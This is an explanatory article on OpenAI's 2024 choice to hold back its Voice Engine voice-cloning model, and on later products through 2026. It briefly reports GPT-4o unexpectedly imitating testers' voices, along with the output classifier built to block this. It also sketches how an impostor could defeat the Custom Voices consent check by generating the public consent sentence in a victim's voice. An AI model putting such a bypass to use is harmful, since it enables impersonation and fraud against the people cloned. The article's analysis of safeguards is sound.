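# OpenAI's 2024 decision to hold back its Voice Engine voice-cloning model

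## How Voice Engine copies a voice, and how OpenAI used it before the announcement

Voice Engine is a text-to-speech (TTS) model, which turns written text into spoken audio. It can also clone a voice, generating new speech that sounds like a particular person from a 15-second recording of them talking. OpenAI announced the model on 29 March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), saying it would preview the model but not release it widely for now because of the risk of misuse. The company had applied to trademark the name just over a week earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024). OpenAI held back the ability to give the model a new voice, but the model itself was already reading text aloud in ChatGPT and in other companies' software.

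### From a 15-second clip to a new sentence

In its March post, OpenAI said almost nothing about how the model worked except that it was small. OpenAI published a fuller account on 7 June 2024, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). It is still short, with no equations, parameter count or list of training data, but it gives the order of operations.

OpenAI trained the model on recordings of speech paired with transcripts, from which it learned to predict the most probable sounds a speaker would make for a given text. Because the model takes account of different voices, accents and speaking styles, it learns how pronunciation varies between speakers. Someone from Glasgow and someone from Texas pronounce "water" quite differently, and the rest of a person's speech is a good guide to which pronunciation to expect. A fifteen-second sample, perhaps forty words at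 an ordinary pace, can therefore be enough, with the model filling in everything else from what it learned about speech in general.

The model generates audio from the text to speak, the 15-second sample and what OpenAI calls "the corresponding text", probably a transcript of the sample. It uses a diffusion process, starting with random noise and removing it in steps until the result closely matches how the speaker in the sample would say the text.

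Diffusion is better known from image generators, and the textbook version works like this. Developers take a clean training example x₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here a_t runs from nearly 1 (an almost clean example) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). A network learns to estimate the noise, ε, from the mixture. To generate a new example, the software starts with pure noise, subtracts part of the noise the network estimates, and repeats the process. In a speech model, the network also receives the text and some form of the speaker's sample, so each subtraction moves the audio towards that text spoken in that person's voice. OpenAI has not said which variant of diffusion Voice Engine uses, or whether it applies the noise to the sound wave itself or to a compressed version of it.

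Tortoise, an open text-to-speech model that also uses diffusion, shows one way such a system can work, though Voice Engine may well be arranged differently. According to *A Lightweight Pipeline for Noisy Speech Voice Cloning and Accurate Lip Sync* (2025), an encoder first turns a clip of three to ten seconds into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the voice. A second network turns the text into an intermediate code that carries rhythm and timing, and a diffusion decoder turns that code into audio.

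### Why it matters that nobody retrains the model

OpenAI stated that it does not fine-tune Voice Engine for any particular speaker. Fine-tuning here would mean training the model further on one person's recordings, so that its internal numbers change to suit that person. *DS-TTS* (2025), a paper on voice cloning, contrasts fine-tuning with extracting a speaker's features from a clip and feeding them to the model to guide its output. When audio is scarce, fine-tuning often overfits, meaning that the model fits the few sentences it has too closely and handles new ones badly.

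Fine-tuning usually takes a lot of audio. *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025) used one to three hours of speech per person for fine-tuning, but only a single clip and its transcript without it. Two of the models it tested struggled to match a voice from one clip, while more recent ones did far better.

*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) introduced VALL-E, a research model that also copied a speaker from a recorded prompt without fine-tuning, more than a year before OpenAI announced Voice Engine. The paper compares this to the way GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, picks up a task from its prompt. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) made the same comparison in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, a blog note that borrows the title of OpenAI's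 June post. He called the method the speech equivalent of prompt engineering, having previously assumed that OpenAI fine-tuned its voices.

This difference matters a lot for safety. Requiring an hour or more of clean audio protects most private people because no such recording of them exists, whereas a voicemail greeting can provide fifteen seconds. Fine-tuning is also a separate job that a company can inspect, delay or refuse before the copied voice exists. Voice Engine doesn't require that job because it can take the voice clip as an input alongside the text. Anyone allowed to submit a clip can therefore clone a voice, so safety depends mostly on controlling who has that access. OpenAI also used watermarks (hidden signals that let someone trace the audio) and monitored use, but these measures mainly help once the audio exists.

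### In use since 2023, with voices OpenAI chose

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and tested the prototype internally on a mix of public and private voice samples. From the summer of 2023 it showed the technology to senior policymakers in several countries and discussed the risks with them. By then it was also preparing voices for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), a casting call went out on 10 May 2023 and drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. The casting team narrowed these to 14 actors, and OpenAI chose five, who recorded in San Francisco in June and July.

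Their voices reached ChatGPT on 25 September 2023, when OpenAI launched a voice mode that let paying users talk with the chatbot. The launch post, OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), said that the underlying model needed only "a few seconds of sample speech". It also warned that malicious actors could use such a model to impersonate public figures or commit fraud, and gave this as the reason for confining it to voice chat. OpenAI had thus published the core of its March 2024 reasoning six months earlier.

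According to that post, Spotify was using the technology in a pilot that translated podcasts into other languages in the podcasters' own voices. OpenAI later dated its private tests with "trusted partners", the small group it allowed to try voice cloning, to late 2023. It did not include Spotify when it described those partners, and it is unclear whether it counted the pilot as part of those tests. Either way, at least one outside company was working with copies of real people's voices by September.

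On 6 November 2023, OpenAI opened the model to developers through its API, which lets outside programmers use OpenAI's models in their own software. It offered one version tuned for speed and another tuned for quality, at prices starting from 1.5 cents per thousand characters of text. In February 2024, Microsoft announced the same voices for its Azure cloud service (Jacobs, 2024, *Announcing OpenAI text-to-speech voices on Azure OpenAI Service and Azure AI Speech*).

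The API offered every user six preset voices, which OpenAI had made with professional actors. A custom voice is made for a single customer, in this case from a recording the customer supplies. In June 2024 OpenAI disclosed that both kinds of voice used the same technology, and that each preset voice was also based on a 15-second sample from an actor. This startled Willison, who had assumed that a company's flagship voices would need far more material.

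Speech Technology's *OpenAI Launches TTS Models and APIs* explained at the time that developers supplied three main inputs to the API: the name of the model, the text, and the voice. The available voices were Alloy, Echo, Fable, Onyx, Nova and Shimmer. If OpenAI had let customers submit their own recordings instead of choosing from that list, it would have been running an open voice-cloning service, probably with little or no change to the model. In March 2024, any paying developer could generate speech with Voice Engine using the preset voices, but only a handful of partners could use it to clone new ones.

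### What the partners did with it

OpenAI described five uses in its March post.

- Age of Learning, an education company, produced scripted voice-overs for children. It also combined Voice Engine with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to answer pupils in real time.
- HeyGen, which makes video avatars for businesses, translated videos into other languages while keeping the speaker's voice. The accent came along too: a sample from a French speaker produced English with a French accent.
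- Dimagi builds software for community health workers, and used Voice Engine with GPT-4 to give them spoken feedback in languages such as Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Dimagi gives the motive elsewhere: supervision of such workers is often understaffed, and automated coaching might fill the gap.
- Livox makes an app for people who cannot speak. Its founder, Carlos Pereira, told Tech Briefs that it usually shows a grid of cards, which can be programmed to speak a sentence when the user activates them. Voice Engine gave those users a choice of less robotic voices, and let multilingual users keep one voice across languages.
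- The Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute at Lifespan, a Rhode Island hospital group, offered the model to patients whose speech had suffered from cancer or neurological illness.

Of the five uses, only HeyGen's and Lifespan's plainly depend on copying a particular person, and Lifespan's use in a hospital is the strongest argument for cloning itself. The other three, as OpenAI described them, needed more variety or more languages than six preset voices could supply, and a larger catalogue of voice actors might have served them nearly as well.

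The patient was Alexis Bogan, whose story O'Brien (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *Meet the 21-year-old woman who lost her voice to disease*. In August 2023 surgeons spent ten hours removing a golf-ball-sized tumour pressing on her brain stem. The operation saved her life but damaged her tongue muscles and vocal cords, and months later her own family still struggled to understand her.

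OpenAI had noticed two of the project's doctors, Fatima Mirza and Rohaid Ali, because they had used a chatbot to simplify their hospital's surgical consent form. The new form was a third as long as the old one and now covers about 40,000 procedures a year, according to Mirza in The Brown Daily Herald's *How Rhode Island physicians are changing patient care using AI* (2025). OpenAI approached the two doctors in early 2024, while looking for medical uses of Voice Engine. Konstantina Svokos, a neurosurgeon, immediately thought of her patient Bogan.

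The doctors needed a recording from before the illness. Bogan found a video she had made for a high-school project, in which she explained how to make a pasta salad. Kitchen noise spoiled parts of it, and the doctors chose to use only 15 seconds. The model needed no more than that, and they also wanted to test whether such a short clip would work, since a future patient might have only a short voicemail. O'Brien loosely describes the clone as "trained" on this clip. According to OpenAI, the clip guided what the model generated but did not change the model.

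The result surprised everyone involved. The voice occasionally mispronounced a word or missed an intonation, but most of these glitches were too slight to notice. The doctors gave Bogan a phone app in April 2024, after OpenAI had already announced that they had restored her voice. Only she could use the app, which speaks what she types. By May she was using it about 40 times a day, to order coffee at a drive-through, ask for things in shops, and talk with her father, who has hearing loss. She once typed "ha ha ha ha" for the children at the preschool where she works, expecting something robotic, and got what sounded like her old laugh. The voice still sounds like a teenager's, and she was unsure how she would feel about that as she got older.

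Older methods would have offered little to Bogan, who had no voice bank, a set of recordings that patients make before they lose their speech. Making one is slow and requires some warning. *Implementing a Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis System for a Patient with Laryngeal Cancer* (2022) cites a study of 61 patients due to have their larynx removed. Clinicians ruled out 31 of them because their voices were already too poor or they did not cooperate well enough, and only 18 of the rest completed the recordings, which ran from 210 to 1,400 sentences each. In a case report in *AI Grand Rounds*, Mirza and colleagues (2024) argue from Bogan's experience that suppressing voice cloning can itself harm patients.

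Her case also shows a problem for anyone designing safeguards. Jeff Harris, who led the product at OpenAI, told O'Brien that the company's next step was a "voice authentication" tool that would let people copy only their own voice. Harris conceded that this could shut out a patient like Bogan, who had suddenly lost the voice she would need to prove who she was. She had only an old recording, which an impostor could also provide. Harris proposed relying on trusted relationships with medical providers, so the safeguard would again depend on who gets access.

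The five uses are weak evidence of how well the model works. OpenAI posted audio clips with them but no listener ratings, error rates, or counts of the people served or the attempts that failed. Such figures are ordinary in this field. In the laryngeal cancer study, listeners scored the synthetic voices, giving the patient's voice 69.40 and one built from a professional speaker 63.63. *The tongue may not move, but the voice will* (Dange, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sets up a prospective study of voice cloning before tongue surgery. A single success cannot replace a planned test of this kind. Bogan's case shows that 15 seconds of imperfect home video can be enough for daily use, but not how often it is enough. For a language like Sheng, where transcribed recordings are probably scarce, outsiders had only the clips OpenAI chose to post.

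## The March 2024 decision and its reception

OpenAI published those clips without a release date or a sign-up form. A spokesperson told Bloomberg, whose report ran in The Straits Times, that about ten developers could use Voice Engine to clone voices as of 29 March 2024. OpenAI wrote that it was "choosing to preview but not widely release this technology at this time", but it continued to sell the preset voices.

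### What OpenAI committed itself to

OpenAI said it held back Voice Engine because of "the potential for synthetic voice misuse", which it barely explained in the post. It was more specific with the New York Times, whose report WRAL TechWire carried as *OpenAI Unveils Artificial Intelligence Technology That Re-Creates Human Voices*. The company particularly feared that copied voices could get past the voice checks guarding online bank accounts. Jeff Harris said that the ability to recreate any voice made the technology dangerous.

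OpenAI's other reason was timing, as it wrote that the risks were "especially top of mind in an election year". Americans were due to elect a president that November. The company did not mention the faked call imitating President Biden that had reached New Hampshire voters in January, though many reporters did.

OpenAI did not say whether a release would depend on the election year ending or on the general risk of misuse, which would continue afterward. It said it would use the tests and public discussion to decide "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale", and that people should know where the technology was heading "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not". Read strictly, these statements do not commit OpenAI to either releasing the model or withholding it.

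The partners had to accept four rules:

- They could not impersonate a person or organisation without consent or a legal right to do so.
- They needed explicit and informed consent from the person whose voice they copied.
- They had to tell their audience clearly that the voices were AI-generated.
- They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices.

The second rule is stricter than the first because it required a person's agreement even when there was a legal right to use their voice. The fourth probably did the most to limit the number of new voices, since each had to go through one of a few companies.

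OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model. The New York Times wrote that OpenAI was still exploring watermarking, while Nover, in *That robot sounds just like you*, wrote that third parties could detect the mark. OpenAI claimed only that it had a watermark and could trace the origin of Voice Engine's audio. If only OpenAI can read the mark, it can't help someone decide whether to trust a phone call.

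OpenAI set two conditions for any broad deployment of synthetic voices. A service should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and it should have a no-go voice list that detects and blocks new voices too similar to those of prominent people. The list would give public figures a second safeguard, which they may need because an impostor can find hours of their speech online. OpenAI did not explain how similar a voice had to be to be blocked, who counted as prominent, or whether a politician could get a copy of their own voice. It also did not say that it would release the model once it had met both conditions.

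OpenAI then recommended four steps for society. It said banks and other institutions should phase out voice as a security check, and it called for exploring policies to protect people's voices. It also wanted the public to be taught what AI can and can't do, including that it can produce deceptive content, and developers to speed up work on tracing where audio and video come from.

The advice to banks is in tension with the first condition. If a bank should stop accepting a voice as proof of identity because software can fake one, a cloning service that checks its customers by voice has much the same weakness and would need further evidence. HeyGen, one of OpenAI's partners, already asked for consent on video before it made an avatar of anyone, according to Axios' *OpenAI reveals artificial intelligence tool to re-create human voices* (2024).

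### The launch planned for 7 March

OpenAI had planned to start selling voice cloning three weeks before the post. BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), citing the technology site TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI intended to add the feature to its API on 7 March 2024 as Custom Voices. OpenAI would first offer it to 100 developers, favouring apps that offered a "social benefit" or showed "innovative and responsible" uses. It had already set prices when it postponed the launch. OpenAI reused the name Custom Voices for a product in December 2025.

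Bloomberg's report broadly supports TechCrunch's account. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI had briefed reporters earlier in March and told them that up to 100 developers would get the tool through an application process. Both reports include that number, but of the two, only TechCrunch's gives the exact date and the product name.

OpenAI had been about to sell voice cloning to as many as 100 developers it would pick itself, but it kept access to about ten. The decision therefore stopped a limited expansion, not a release to everyone. Harris told the New York Times that OpenAI had no immediate plans to make money from the technology. That may well have been true on 29 March, but it would have been hard to say at the start of the month.

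The trademark application is weaker evidence. OpenAI filed it on 19 March, and the Associated Press, in its report for Fortune, took it as a sign that the company probably wanted to enter the speech recognition and digital voice assistant business. The copy of the record at USPTO.report (2024) shows an "intent to use" filing, in which the applicant declares a genuine intention to trade under the name. The long list of goods covers voice assistants, text-to-speech software and developer kits. The item closest to cloning is software that generates voices from prompts, including spoken ones, so most of the list would fit the preset voices just as well. AI Business' *OpenAI Offers Clue to Voice Assistant Plans* also cautioned that companies file many trademarks that never become products.

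OpenAI applied to trademark the name twelve days after the launch date it had missed, so it had presumably not given up on using the name commercially. BGR was wrong to write that OpenAI had trademarked the tool. According to the filing history in TrademarkDir's *VOICE ENGINE* (2024), the trademark office issued a final refusal on 31 May 2025 and treated the application as abandoned that September because OpenAI had not responded in time.

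### Why the plan changed

OpenAI's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company scaled back its plans after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers. The simplest reading is that OpenAI asked whether giving a hundred developers access was too many, was told it was, and changed its plans. It held back a product that was nearly ready, which is some evidence of sincerity.

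But OpenAI knew about these dangers before March. It had given much the same warning in September 2023, and the robocall imitating Biden went out in January. The company still planned to launch on 7 March, so caution explains the change of plan only if the feedback contained something new or made OpenAI weigh the known risks differently.

In the BGR article, Chris Smith suggests that OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid controversy in an election year. One fake recording of a candidate, traced back to OpenAI, would have badly hurt the company even if it changed no votes. This motive is hard to separate from caution, because preventing misuse is also how OpenAI would avoid a scandal. But if the election had been its only concern, OpenAI could have released the model afterward, and Smith found that cloning was still limited to a short list of partners in May 2025. Fear of an election scandal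 may have started the delay, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

Another possible motive is fear of regulation, for which the evidence is mostly timing. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, had responded to the Biden call by declaring AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. Nover noted that on 28 March, the day before OpenAI's post, New Hampshire's legislature passed a law requiring disclosure in political adverts that use AI. OpenAI might reasonably have held back to avoid provoking stricter rules. However, it used the same post to ask for policies on people's voices, which is more consistent with hoping to influence the rules than with simply wanting to avoid lawmakers' attention.

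OpenAI may also have seen little point in launching Voice Engine shortly before its replacement. By 7 June 2024 the company was writing of "previous models like Voice Engine" and comparing them with GPT-4o, a newer model that handles audio directly. This explanation is conjecture, and no statement from the company supports it.

The public record does not show which of these motives mattered most. It does not include the feedback, the names of those who gave it, or any account of who at OpenAI made the decision and when. Caution has the best direct support, because OpenAI gave it as its reason and the delay outlasted the election. But OpenAI was describing its own motives, and several could have contributed to the decision.

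### How the press reported it

The Associated Press noted that authorities in New Hampshire were investigating the Biden robocalls. The danger was therefore real, but the agency also reported that several startups already sold voice cloning, some of them to the general public, so OpenAI's restraint would not keep the technology out of circulation. Other outlets each focused their headlines on one aspect. The Guardian called the tool too risky for general release, Ars Technica gave misuse as the reason for holding it back, and The Verge highlighted the 15-second sample.

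The emphasis on 15 seconds made OpenAI look further ahead than it was. The reporter for NPR Illinois (2024) said that cloning used to take eight hours of audio for a substandard copy and that OpenAI's tool now did it well in seconds. That fairly described the field's progress, but VALL-E had already worked from a short clip. Wright (2024), in *AI experts weigh the opportunities & risks of OpenAI’s Voice Engine*, went further and wrongly told readers of The Drum, a marketing magazine, that services such as ElevenLabs could not recreate a real person's voice. According to Nover, the maker of the Biden robocall admitted producing it for $150 with technology from ElevenLabs.

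Treating OpenAI as the sole keeper of a dangerous ability is an important mistake. If others were already selling that ability, the case for holding back has to rest on what OpenAI in particular would have added. In a report that KSL NewsRadio ran as *OpenAI says it's working on AI that mimics human voices* (2024), CNN said OpenAI had been unusually good at getting large numbers of people to adopt its tools. That is a decent argument against putting cloning into ChatGPT, but a weaker one against a trial with a hundred approved developers.

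Reporters also disagreed about how final the decision was. AFP's report for Philstar (2024) said OpenAI would keep tight control until safeguards were in place, which suggests that a release would eventually follow. Carroll, drawing on The Guardian's report, wrote in *OpenAI Reconsiders Its Voice Duplication Tool* that OpenAI was "nixing a planned rollout". OpenAI's phrase "whether and how" supports neither account, because it left open whether there would be a release.

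Sceptics suspected that the announcement was a sales technique. Biometric Update's *OpenAI says its voice cloning tool is too effective for public release* remarked that OpenAI "has rung this particular bell before", citing among other examples Sora, the video generator that OpenAI had shown in February but not released. The article overstated OpenAI's warning, claiming that the company's tests showed the tool would almost certainly be misused if widely released, whereas OpenAI had written only of a potential for misuse. Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT maker's new AI is so good that you can't be trusted* recalled that Meta had also judged its speech model Voicebox too risky for wider release.

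The preview brought OpenAI publicity. The company played Bloomberg's reporter a clip of its chief executive, Sam Altman, explaining the technology in a cloned voice that the reporter could not tell from his real one. The clip was excellent advertising for a product not yet on sale. But the publicity doesn't show that the warning was insincere, because if OpenAI had cared only about attention, it could have had plenty from the launch it cancelled.

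### Was a limited test the right response?

Several commentators thought OpenAI had acted well. Andrew Grotto, a security fellow at Stanford who had worked on cybersecurity policy under Presidents Obama and Trump, told Wright that OpenAI was "doing the right thing" by waiting for more guardrails against abuse. Carroll called the decision "entirely understandable". A year later, Smith was still glad of the delay because users had promptly made deepfakes with a new image generator that OpenAI released in ChatGPT with looser safety policies. Smith expected ordinary people to do the same with their friends' voices.

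Marietje Schaake, a policy fellow at Stanford and a former member of the European Parliament, was less impressed. In a video of 3 April 2024, *OpenAI is risk-testing Voice Engine, but the risks are clear*, she described a small meeting about a year earlier where someone asked her to read out a seemingly random paragraph. Soon afterwards, the loudspeakers played a very convincing imitation of her voice saying things she had never said and never would. She said the software was a prototype of Voice Engine. Her account roughly matches OpenAI's statement that it showed the technology to senior policymakers from the summer of 2023, although "about a year ago" would put her meeting slightly earlier.

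Schaake argued that nobody needed a limited trial to understand the risks, because fraudsters had already imitated Biden and criminals had sent parents messages asking for money in what sounded like their child's voice. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that scammers were taking full advantage of cloned voices. Schaake agreed that the technology might help people who had lost their voices and thought this use well worth exploring. She also credited the telecoms regulator with setting a limit on robocalls. But she wanted independent assessment of new voice technology and the same rules for every company, including those racing to release it. She expected that one of them would eventually make cloning widely available and that everyone would then have to deal with the consequences.

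Her first point needs qualifying, because a company can know that criminals clone voices without knowing whether its safeguards will stop them. OpenAI said that it was using the trial to inform those safeguards, but the trial was poorly suited to testing them. The partners were organisations OpenAI trusted, under contract not to impersonate anyone, and they could not let ordinary users, the people a consent check would have to deal with, create voices. A trial like this can show what good uses look like and whether the audio is convincing, but very little about how a determined fraudster would behave.

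OpenAI's second defence does not depend on what the trial could measure. In June 2024 it wrote that the preview "aimed to raise awareness" of what synthetic voices could do and to promote the four steps. If competitors are going to release cloning anyway, an early public demonstration gives banks and legislators some time to prepare. Nover likewise saw the announcement as "less like a product launch and more like a warning shot". The argument is sound, but a warning cannot have been the whole purpose from the start, because OpenAI had planned to sell the feature on 7 March. The announcement also came two months after the news from New Hampshire, which had already alerted those who followed it.

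Despite their different tones, OpenAI and Schaake both expected voice cloning to become widely available whatever OpenAI did, and both wanted public policy to respond. OpenAI mostly asked the rest of society to adapt. Its call for policies on people's voices could have led to rules for developers, but the company did not propose that an outside body examine its model. Schaake wanted obligations on the companies themselves, so that a careful firm's restraint would not simply leave the market to a careless one. *Attack of the Voice Clones*, published in May 2024 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that tested popular cloning tools, also called for regulation to create a level playing field.

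## What OpenAI released afterwards, from GPT-4o to Custom Voices

On 13 May 2024, six weeks after the Voice Engine post, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and audio in a single neural network. Like Voice Engine, GPT-4o could imitate a voice from a short clip. OpenAI again had to decide whether to release voice cloning, this time in a model it was preparing to put into ChatGPT.

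### GPT-4o and its preset voices

OpenAI kept voice cloning out of GPT-4o. In June 2024 it wrote that it would restrict the model's speech to preset voices from professional actors, in line with its caution over Voice Engine. The *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report OpenAI published that August, explains how.

OpenAI called the danger "unauthorized voice generation". A user might upload a clip of someone and ask for a speech in that person's voice, a risk OpenAI considered very similar to Voice Engine's. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o also began to sound like the user without being asked. In a recording that accompanies the web edition of OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, the model exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice much like the tester's.

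GPT-4o's design suggests how this could happen. The model took its preset voice from an audio sample in the system message, the instructions that precede a conversation, and OpenAI trained it on examples in which the right answer used that voice. The sample served as an input, like the 15-second clip for Voice Engine. The user's speech was also an input, and presumably the model sometimes continued in the user's voice instead.

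As a second safeguard, OpenAI built a classifier that checked GPT-4o's speech as it was generated and blocked the output if the speaker did not match the chosen preset. OpenAI reported a recall (the share of real deviations caught) of 1.0 both in English and in other languages. Precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal.

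These are strong results, but they come from an internal test, and OpenAI did not publish the number of clips or define the "meaningful deviations" it counted. The precision figures are also a poor guide to how often the classifier would interrupt innocent users. If half the test clips contained a deviation and the classifier caught them all, a precision of 0.96 would mean it wrongly flagged about 4% of the acceptable clips. If GPT-4o deviated in only one real conversation in a thousand, that error rate would produce about 40 false alarms for every correct alarm. The real proportions may be quite different, but OpenAI acknowledged that the check ended more non-English conversations than necessary.

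OpenAI used Voice Engine in this safety testing while customers were still waiting for voice cloning. The company turned written test questions into speech so that it could reuse existing tests on a model that takes spoken input. It also used Voice Engine to generate questions from 27 English voice samples, whose speakers came from a wide range of countries. GPT-4o did marginally, but not significantly, worse with these voices than with OpenAI's own preset voices.

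Using preset voices did not prevent a dispute over imitation. The actor Scarlett Johansson, who had declined to voice ChatGPT in September 2023, raised concerns in May 2024 about a preset called Sky. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress, cast before anyone approached Johansson, and paused it "out of respect". Her publicist said in Popular Science's *OpenAI pulls ChatGPT voice that’s totally ‘not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson’* (2024) that the company did so reluctantly, after two letters from her lawyers. By OpenAI's account, it used no recording of Johansson, so a consent check on recordings would not have prevented the dispute.

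### Partner tests continue in 2025

On 20 March 2025, almost a year after the Voice Engine announcement, OpenAI launched gpt-4o-mini-tts, a text-to-speech model for developers. Developers could tell the model how to speak, for instance like a sympathetic customer service agent, but could still choose only from preset voices. OpenAI said in *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025) that it monitored the output to make sure it matched those presets, and that it was exploring ways for developers to bring their own voices. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new AI voice models with customizable speaking styles* suggested that GPT-4o's broader abilities had by then replaced Voice Engine.

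The trusted partners were still using Voice Engine, however. In a statement to TechCrunch that BGR quoted in May 2025, OpenAI listed their uses as speech therapy, language learning, customer support, video game characters and AI avatars. Customer support and game characters were not among the five uses OpenAI had described in March 2024. The trial seems to have moved towards ordinary business uses. Customer support was also one of the first uses OpenAI mentioned when it began to sell cloning more broadly seven months later.

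### Sora 2 copies its users' voices

Before that, OpenAI let ordinary people copy their voices in a video app. On 30 September 2025 it launched Sora 2, which generates video with matching speech, and an iPhone app built around it. The app was free and invitation-only, and at first it was available only in the United States and Canada. Its main attraction was cameos, later renamed characters, which placed a real person in generated scenes.

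The feature copied voices as well as faces. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described a model that could observe a video of someone and reproduce their "appearance and voice" in any scene, and its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) stated, "Likeness includes your appearance and your voice." Sora could therefore clone a real person's voice and use it to generate new speech, eighteen months after OpenAI had declined to release Voice Engine widely. Sora was also the kind of tool OpenAI had forbidden its partners to build in 2024, one that let individual users create their own voices.

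To make a cameo, a user recorded a short video in the app to verify their identity and capture their likeness. According to NDTV's *Explained*, Sora users had to read out a short string of numbers, turn their head in various directions and record a brief audio clip. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts Sora 2 AI video generator app with sound and self-insertion* reported that OpenAI meant these challenges to prevent impersonation. Someone with only a sample of another person's voice, such as a voicemail greeting, could not easily produce a video of that person reading the right numbers and turning their head, though they might have managed it with good deepfake software.

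The user then decided who else could put them in a video. A friend with permission could make the user's copy say something new. But the user could see every video that included the copy, even drafts, and could delete any of them or withdraw permission.

OpenAI also blocked depictions of real people who had not opted in, according to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI said it took measures against depictions of public figures unless they used the cameo feature themselves. This is close to the no-go voice list that OpenAI proposed in March 2024, and it settled a question left open then by allowing politicians to agree to copies of their own voices. It is unclear how well the block worked for voices. OpenAI reported stopping 98.4% of the sexual content that used someone's likeness in its tests, but published no equivalent figure for imitated speech.

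Sora's users got a copied voice only as part of a video. Downloaded videos carried a visible moving watermark, but anyone could have extracted the soundtrack to get the voice without it. OpenAI's internal audio search tool might still have traced the extracted audio. OpenAI closed the app and website on 26 April 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists 24 September as the end date for developers' access.

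### Custom Voices goes on sale

OpenAI extended voice cloning to more of its business customers in December 2025. It released four audio models with the date 15 December in their names, three that generate speech and one that transcribes it. A week later, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access to Custom Voices" alongside the models. Counting from 15 December, this was 21 months after the launch OpenAI had abandoned on 7 March 2024, about twenty and a half months after it announced Voice Engine, and just over thirteen months after the US election.

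"Broader" implies that some customers already had access. Salama also wrote that the new models made custom voices more natural and more faithful to the original sample, which suggests someone had already used them with older models. The post names none of these customers. The trusted partners still testing in May are the most likely candidates, but there may have been others.

OpenAI limited the product to "eligible customers" for safety reasons but did not publish the criteria. It told interested companies to contact their account director or OpenAI's sales team. Its examples were a customer support agent and a brand avatar, whereas the plan for March 2024 had favoured apps with a "social benefit". The patients and health workers featured prominently in the Voice Engine announcement did not appear in this one.

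Salama did not mention Voice Engine either. The voices worked with newer models, including gpt-4o-mini-tts, so OpenAI was selling the voice cloning it had held back in 2024, apparently without releasing Voice Engine itself.

### How a customer copies a voice

In October 2026, OpenAI's guide for developers set out the following procedure:

1. The company applies through OpenAI's sales staff, who have to enable the feature for it.
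2. The speaker records a set sentence, available in 16 languages, stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it for a synthetic voice model. Any departure from the script makes the request fail.
3. The company uploads a separate sample of up to 60 seconds, in the tone and at the pace it wants the copy to have.
4. OpenAI checks that both recordings come from the same speaker, and rejects the request if they do not. Otherwise it returns an identifier, which the company uses to select the new voice in its software.

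Each organisation can make at most 20 voices this way. The 60-second limit was recent, as OpenAI's *Text to speech* guide still set it at 30 seconds in August 2026. For GPT-Live, its newest voice model, OpenAI asked for at least five seconds of actual speech and recommended a recording of 10 seconds or more. The longer limit probably helps with quality, since a clip like the one Voice Engine needed would still be long enough.

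These rules compare with the 2024 terms as follows.

| | Voice Engine partners, 2024 | Custom Voices, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could copy a voice | About ten trusted partners | Eligible customers, through sales staff |
| Evidence of consent | Partner's agreement to obtain it | Recorded sentence, matched to the sample |
| Length of sample | 15 seconds | Up to 60 seconds |
| Number of voices | No published limit | 20 per organisation |
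| Tools for users to make their own voices | Forbidden | No published rule |
| Telling listeners | Required | Required |
| Watermark | Yes | Announced for supported GPT-Live audio |
| No-go voice list | Proposed for any broad release | No public mention |

The biggest change is in the evidence of consent. In 2024 OpenAI relied on its partners to obtain the speaker's agreement, but by 2026 it required a recording and checked it. This largely meets the first condition it had set for broad deployment, which was verified consent.

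The check has the weakness OpenAI had warned banks about. The consent sentence is public, so an impostor could use another company's software to generate it in the victim's voice, then submit a real clip of the victim as the sample. The two recordings might well match. OpenAI has not published an error rate for the speaker check or said whether it looks for synthetic speech. The sales staff may be the more important safeguard, because a fraudster would first have to convince them they represented a legitimate business.

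The sentence is also narrow, because the speaker agrees only to OpenAI creating a voice model, not to what the customer will have the voice say. An actor who wants to rule out political adverts, for example, would need a separate contract with the customer.

Alexis Bogan, the Rhode Island patient, could not have followed this procedure on her own, because after surgery she could not have read the consent sentence in a matching voice. Harris had foreseen this problem, but OpenAI's public guide offers no exception for patients like her. The company could still make an exception privately, as it did for her.

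OpenAI's public documentation for Custom Voices doesn't mention the second condition, a no-go voice list. The guide refers customers to a Text-to-Speech Supplemental Agreement for further terms, but OpenAI does not appear to have published that agreement. Outsiders can't tell whether the company compares new voices with those of prominent people without saying so, or whether its staff turn down suspicious requests.

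### GPT-Live and voices made from a description

OpenAI introduced GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time, in ChatGPT on 8 July 2026. CMOtech reported that users again got only a fixed set of voices, with safeguards against imitating real people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company's testers found that the model complied with OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation even without the surrounding safety systems. Two years earlier, GPT-4o had sometimes imitated its users by accident, but the card gives no figures for GPT-Live's compliance, so it is hard to say how much had improved.

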